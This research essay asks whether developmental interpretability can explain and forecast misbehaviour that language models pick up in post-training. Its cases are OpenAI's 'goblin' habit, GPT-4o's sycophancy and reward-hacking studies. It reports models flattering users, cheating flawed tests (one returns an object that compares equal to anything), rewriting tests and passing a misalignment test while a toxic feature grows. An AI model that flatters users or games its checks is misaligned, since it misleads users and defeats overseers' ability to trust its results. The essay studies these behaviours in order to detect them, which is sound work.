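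After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI broke down the usage records by personality, a setting that lets users choose the model's style. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

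Next they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. This is good evidence, though outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing the word in otherwise identical outputs and scoring them again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score.

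The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The investigators tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, with invented numbers, mentions might rise from 2 to 10 per 1,000 outputs with the prompt, and from 0.2 to 1 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from outputs with the prompt to those without it.

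Later training seems to have spread it further. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for the next round of fine-tuning. Some of these outputs contained goblins, which made the model more likely to produce them, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many. It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but that only shows that fewer people were using the Nerdy prompt. Testing the cause would require a model trained without the reward or the filtered examples. GPT-5.5 was not such a model, because its training started before the investigators found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had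 to instruct it in its Codex prompt not to mention them.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier OpenAI had investigated a more serious case. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in early May.

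The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update included none specifically for flattery, and the other results looked good.

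Withdrawing the update removed the behaviour, which shows that something in the update was responsible, but not which change or how much each contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the update with one change left out at a time, and its explanation reports no such experiment. The goblin investigation traced the behaviour further because investigators could compare the rewards given to outputs for the same task with and without an easily counted word.

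### What would a circuit have added?

The table grades these cases by the four parts of a developmental explanation.

| Case | Mechanism | Time | Cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Persona features; shared attention heads in one small model | Late for code, early for medical advice; a sharp internal change is disputed | Fine-tuning data; the origin of the features is only correlational | Retraining on good data, steering, replacing heads |
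| Reward hacking (Wang and colleagues) | A deception feature, in GPT-4o only | Gradual growth during reinforcement learning, in o3-mini only | A grader that missed cheating | Retraining with a stricter grader |
| Reward hacking (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Not identified | As the model learned to cheat | Rewarded cheating without permission | Retraining with permission to cheat |
| Goblins (OpenAI) | Not identified | Tracked during training and across versions | Nerdy reward, then reused outputs | Comparison of rewards, no retraining reported |
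| Flattery (OpenAI) | Not identified | One update | Several changes, including user feedback | Withdrawal of the whole update |

Explanations of misbehaviour acquired in post-training are usually strongest on the cause and weakest on the mechanism, nearly the reverse of explanations of the best-known correct circuits. This is partly because post-training takes little compute to repeat. Developers also want to stop the behaviour, so they look for causes they can change, such as a reward or a dataset.

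Finding the circuit for writing "goblin", including every attention head involved, would not have shown OpenAI that the Nerdy reward was the source of the behaviour. The reward was part of how the company trained the model, and the weights contain no record of it, so OpenAI would still have needed the training logs.

An internal account of the model could have helped explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. The reward may have strengthened a feature for playful characters that is also active without that prompt, or the reused outputs may have taught the model to use the words independently of any persona. Ablating the playful feature would distinguish these possibilities, since goblins without the prompt should become rare in the first case and persist in the second. If the cause was a general shift in character, filtering out creature words would do little to prevent it.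 An internal account might also have led to a better fix for GPT-5.5 than an instruction not to mention goblins. Vetter and colleagues cut misaligned answers to around 1 per cent in some models by adjusting a single feature, without retraining.

A feature would probably have been enough for both purposes, though. The case for a full circuit is stronger when one feature has several effects. For example, Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and they don't know why. Explaining this would require tracing the feature through later layers to the components that use it.

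Internal evidence is most valuable for misbehaviour that is hard to count, such as lying, which a keyword search can't identify the way it can find the word "goblin". The copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat got a perfect score on the main misalignment test even though its toxic persona feature had become more active. Internal evidence also matters because reward logs and usage records are private, so outside researchers studying a released model usually have neither. If the model is open, its weights may be the only evidence they can examine.

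## Can developmental methods give warning before misbehaviour appears?

OpenAI traced its goblins only after users had seen them. Developers would rather notice a dangerous habit while a model is still training, and this was one of the original hopes of developmental interpretability in the narrow sense. In their 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues wanted to detect when structural changes happen in training, locate them in a subset of the weights, and work out how they fit with existing structures. Detection alone would have some value, because other researchers would know which checkpoints to examine. Ideally, developers could stop a model from forming misaligned values or a capacity for deception, or abort the run when they saw either forming.

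Using developmental methods for early warning depends on the assumption that what matters for safety forms in transitions researchers can detect. Hoogland and colleagues named several ways this approach could fail besides gradual learning. Transitions might be so frequent that researchers couldn't tell which ones deserve attention, or each might involve so much of the network that they would have to reinterpret all of it every time.

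### A detector that needs no known mechanism

The agenda's main tool is the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity. If many different small nudges to all of a trained network's weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the weights don't need to be set precisely, and the coefficient is low.

To define it exactly, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

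V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a second geometric quantity that often equals 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. Take a network with a single weight *w*. If the loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second valley is flatter, so it leaves ten times as much room.

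Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's. In theory, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training hasn't reached. Researchers apply the estimate anyway because it gives stable results.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the coefficient through the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other saw pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next one. They marked the end of a stage wherever the coefficient levelled off, which gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

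| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It learned common three- and four-token phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| Linear rule | 0–1,000 | It learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
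| Linear rule | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| Linear rule | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It got worse on unusually large inputs |

They found no significant change in the final stage of either model. Other random seeds produced similar stages.

The match is encouraging but not conclusive. A network is always changing during training, so researchers who choose their measures after seeing the stages will probably find a change that fits each one. The evidence from induction heads is more persuasive because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how to measure them. Hoogland and colleagues say a causal link between the coefficient and the changes has not yet been shown.

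In the last row of the table, the model got worse on large inputs while it kept improving on typical ones, and the coefficient fell over the same period. Many of the weights that rescale the model's activations before its output also shrank to zero, so its output came to depend on only a few dimensions of those activations. The researchers suspect that this explains part of the fall in the coefficient. They did not test whether it also caused the errors, for example by restoring the weights. The coefficient alone would not have revealed the errors, because someone still had to think of testing large inputs.

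### Small, gradual and unnoticed changes

Like the average loss, the coefficient may hardly change when a model acquires a rare behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive users in one unusual situation. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to show up. They propose measuring the coefficient for one part of the network at a time, or on one kind of data, which later work has begun to do. Proponents of the agenda have argued that researchers will find the large transitions first and the smaller ones as their tools improve. They concede that the approach could fail if every transition that matters for safety is too small to find with reasonable resources.

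Some dangerous behaviour may also develop without any transition. Proponents accept this too, but reply that sudden changes are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them. Starting with sudden changes is reasonable, but a slow change can do just as much harm if nobody is measuring it. In the post-training cases above, the evidence for a gradual build-up of misalignment was better than the evidence for a sudden internal change. A detector designed for transitions could miss such a build-up entirely.

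A more basic problem is that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually work backwards from the finished network. In the language model in the table, for example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any measurable sign of it. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen what those heads became, so the result doesn't show that the method could have given an early warning.

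Hoogland and colleagues give a good partial reply when they call the local learning coefficient an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures such as those for grokking, since researchers can compute it without first understanding the mechanism. But they add that someone still has to interpret any change it reveals.

A change is much harder to interpret when it produces an error that nobody has thought to test for. Researchers would have to guess both the error and the inputs that trigger it, and most of their tests would come back normal even if something was wrong. Developers can't abort every run in which the coefficient moves, because it also moves when the model learns something useful.

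Even finding when a known fault began takes some care. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches a model's saved outputs for the point at which cheating began. In the three successful cases, the agent identified a suspicious pattern, found one point in training before the pattern appeared and one after, and narrowed the interval between them. Researchers who compare only the beginning and end of training can mistake the time a shortcut became obvious for the time it first emerged. The successful cases mostly involved shortcuts that leave visible traces, such as stock phrases and templates, and in all of them the cheating had already happened.

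### Flagging bad training data

Some methods make predictions. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can find a trait's direction from a plain-language description. Developers can then measure how far a model moves along that direction during fine-tuning, much as Nghiem and colleagues did with their seven traits.

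Researchers can also check the data before training on it. For each training example, they measure how far its activations differ from those of the base model's usual answer along the direction for a trait such as flattery. Suppose, hypothetically, that an example scores 3 on the flattery direction and the base model's answer scores 1. The difference of 2 suggests that training on many such examples would make the model more flattering. According to the textbook, this check catches problematic examples that ordinary content filters miss.

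This method uses a direction inside the model that has a causal role in the trait, since subtracting it suppresses the trait. But the direction doesn't identify a circuit, and flagging a training example only gives a statistical prediction of what training will do. Developers also have to name the trait first. OpenAI probably wouldn't have thought to look for a persona vector for goblins, although one for playfulness might have caught them.

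### Forecasting reward hacking

Reward hacking is well suited to forecasting studies because researchers can often set up the loophole themselves and count how often a model uses it. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2 with a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings, and compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. A change counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while another language model judged the answer less helpful, which happened in 127 of 1,920 cases.

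Abahana then tried to predict these cases from measurements taken at the earlier checkpoint, such as the two scores, the length and repetitiveness of the answer, and how far the model had drifted from its starting point. His forecast had an ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means it gave a randomly chosen hacking case a higher risk than a randomly chosen other case 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

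The forecast would be less useful in practice than that suggests, because hacking was rare. It caught 79 per cent of the hacking cases, but only about 17 per cent of its warnings were right. By these figures, it gave about 180 warnings over 576 test cases, of which 30 were correct. Abahana recommends using such warnings only to decide which answers to check more closely. He also notes that the training and test cases came from the same prompts and training runs, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

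Part of the forecast's success may only reflect scores drifting back towards their average. Hacking here means that reward rises while helpfulness falls, and an answer that starts with a low reward and a high helpfulness score has more room to move in both directions. The forecast treated both starting scores as signs of risk and gave the most weight to helpfulness. Although the paper's subtitle uses the word "mechanistic", the result is a correlation, because none of the measurements identifies a circuit or feature in the model that produces the answers.

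Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closer to a mechanism. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose automatic tests had three loopholes. One let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it got past them. Their score was the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well, as judged by two other language models.

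The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. The researchers defined sustained cheating as cheating on at least 25 per cent of answers at two evaluations in a row. They chose the 0.35 threshold for description and did not fix it in advance, so the 40-step lead is only approximate. Stronger evidence of warning comes from checkpoints where the model still cheated less than 5 per cent of the time. Twenty steps later, the model cheated 5 per cent of the time if the checkpoint's score had been low and 37 per cent if it had been high, so the score contained information that the current rate of cheating did not.

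Next, the researchers looked for directions in the activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's ability to program when no tests were involved. It also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, so the directions seem to matter for satisfying tests in general. These results are causal evidence about features, but the directions came from step 200, after the cheating had begun, so the finding that they were already visible in earlier checkpoints is retrospective. The questions don't have this problem, but they required the researchers to know the loopholes.

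A low rate of cheating can be misleading. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to a reward without loopholes, cheating fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but the score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the loopholes after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score stayed high even while the model hardly cheated, so it measures whether a model has learned to cheat, and predicts cheating only if the reward still has loopholes.

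Cheating can also decline without any change to the reward. Wu and Tang (2026) found in *From Rebound to Remedy* that two small models tried to rewrite their tests in roughly the first ten steps, but mostly failed because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. The models went back to solving the problems, but later resumed cheating with tests that passed automatically. A developer who tracked only the rate of attempts would have wrongly concluded from the early decline that the problem was over.

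### A forecast made before training

The most convincing forecast doesn't look inside the model at all. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when cheating will take over before the training run begins. Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each programming problem: that the model solves it, cheats, or does neither. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts, works out which of them training would reward, and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

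new shift = (1 + ηA) × old shift + ηb,

where the shift is how far training has moved the model towards a behaviour on one problem, η is the learning rate, and *A* and *b* depend on the attempts just drawn. *A* strengthens or weakens a tendency that already exists, while *b* can start a new one, which allows cheating on one problem to spread to others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to make predictions for eight training set-ups of a model with 4 billion. For each set-up, they predicted the median step at which at least half of the attempts would be cheating, and were off by 11.3 per cent on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5 per cent, because repeated runs vary a great deal. The initial rate of cheating predicted this step poorly, since some models that cheated more at first took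 longer to reach it.

They also used the simulator to choose four new orders in which to present the problems, then trained real models on them to test the prediction. Cheating became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders. The researchers had acted on a prediction and got roughly the result they expected, which none of the internal methods has achieved. The simulator still depends on a known loophole and a reliable way to count cheating.

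EleutherAI, a research group, has had mixed results with importance sampling, which estimates how likely a rare behaviour is by nudging the model towards it and correcting for the nudge. The method gave poor estimates of the probability of an exploit early in training, but it was more useful for telling when a model was on track to learn one.

| Method | What it uses | Evidence of a mechanism | What researchers must know first |
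|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Directions in activations | A feature that affects behaviour | The trait |
| Abahana | Scores and properties of answers | None | How to recognise hacking |
| Beigi and colleagues | Answers to questions, then directions in activations | Features that affect cheating | The loopholes |
| Deng and colleagues | Counts of behaviour in earlier runs | None | The loophole and how to detect its use |

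All four methods work only if someone has already thought of the misbehaviour. The local learning coefficient doesn't require this, but nobody in this work has used it to forecast reward hacking.

### From training data to structure

Newer tools from Timaeus, the research organisation that pursues the 2023 agenda, might help with interpretation. In a talk, Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, described measuring how a network would respond to a small change in its training data. If *h* is the size of the change and φ is some property of the network, then approximately

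φ after the change = φ before + χh.

Researchers can estimate the number χ, called a susceptibility, from a trained network by sampling nearby weights, without retraining. When φ concerns a single attention head, the susceptibilities show which training examples that head is most closely tied to. In a small language model, patterns in these numbers separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others and picked out the repeated text that the circuit handles. A related tool estimates how much each training example affects the model's loss on every other example.

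Hoogland's longer-term aim is "patterning", which means choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure. He mentions one simple experiment in which a colleague tried to remove a feature by altering the data. If patterning can be made reliable, it would supply the tested cause in the data that most developmental explanations lack.

Hoogland cites flattery and reward hacking as reasons for the research, but his worked examples are the induction circuit and the way an image model groups animals and objects. He doesn't trace an error in any of them, although the method seems to allow it. Researchers could let φ be a Pythia model's preference for the verb that matches the nearest noun, calculate which training sentences increase it most, and retrain a small model without those sentences. If the preference didn't appear, they would have traced a systematic error to its source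 in the data.

### What would count as a successful warning

To show that developmental methods can give warning, researchers would need a test in which the people watching the model don't know what is going to go wrong. It could work like this:

1. One team trains 40 small models. Half of them have a flaw in their data or reward that teaches some misbehaviour, of a kind that nobody used when developing the warning method. The other half have a harmless change of similar size.
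2. A second team publishes its rule for raising an alarm, then receives the checkpoints one at a time. With each alarm, it has to say which components have changed and on what inputs it expects the model to misbehave.
3. A third team gets the same checkpoints and the same computing budget, but may test only the models' behaviour.
4. After each of the second team's alarms, a coin toss decides whether that team may intervene, for example by ablating the components or removing some of the data.

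The harmless changes matter because harmless fine-tuning can move a model's activations in much the same direction as harmful fine-tuning, as Nghiem and colleagues found with school mathematics. The coin toss is necessary because a model that behaves well after an intervention might have behaved well without it.

The second team would succeed if its alarms came before the misbehaviour passed a preset level, rarely went off for the harmless models, and outperformed the third team's. It should also correctly describe which inputs trigger the misbehaviour, and its interventions should prevent misbehaviour that appears in the models without them. Early alarms without a correct description would still be useful but would achieve only the first of the agenda's goals.

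Such a test takes a manageable amount of compute for small models. Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs in about 9,000 GPU hours. They plan to release data on what the models did at each step but don't mention releasing weights, so a team that wanted to look inside the models would probably have to repeat the runs and save the checkpoints.
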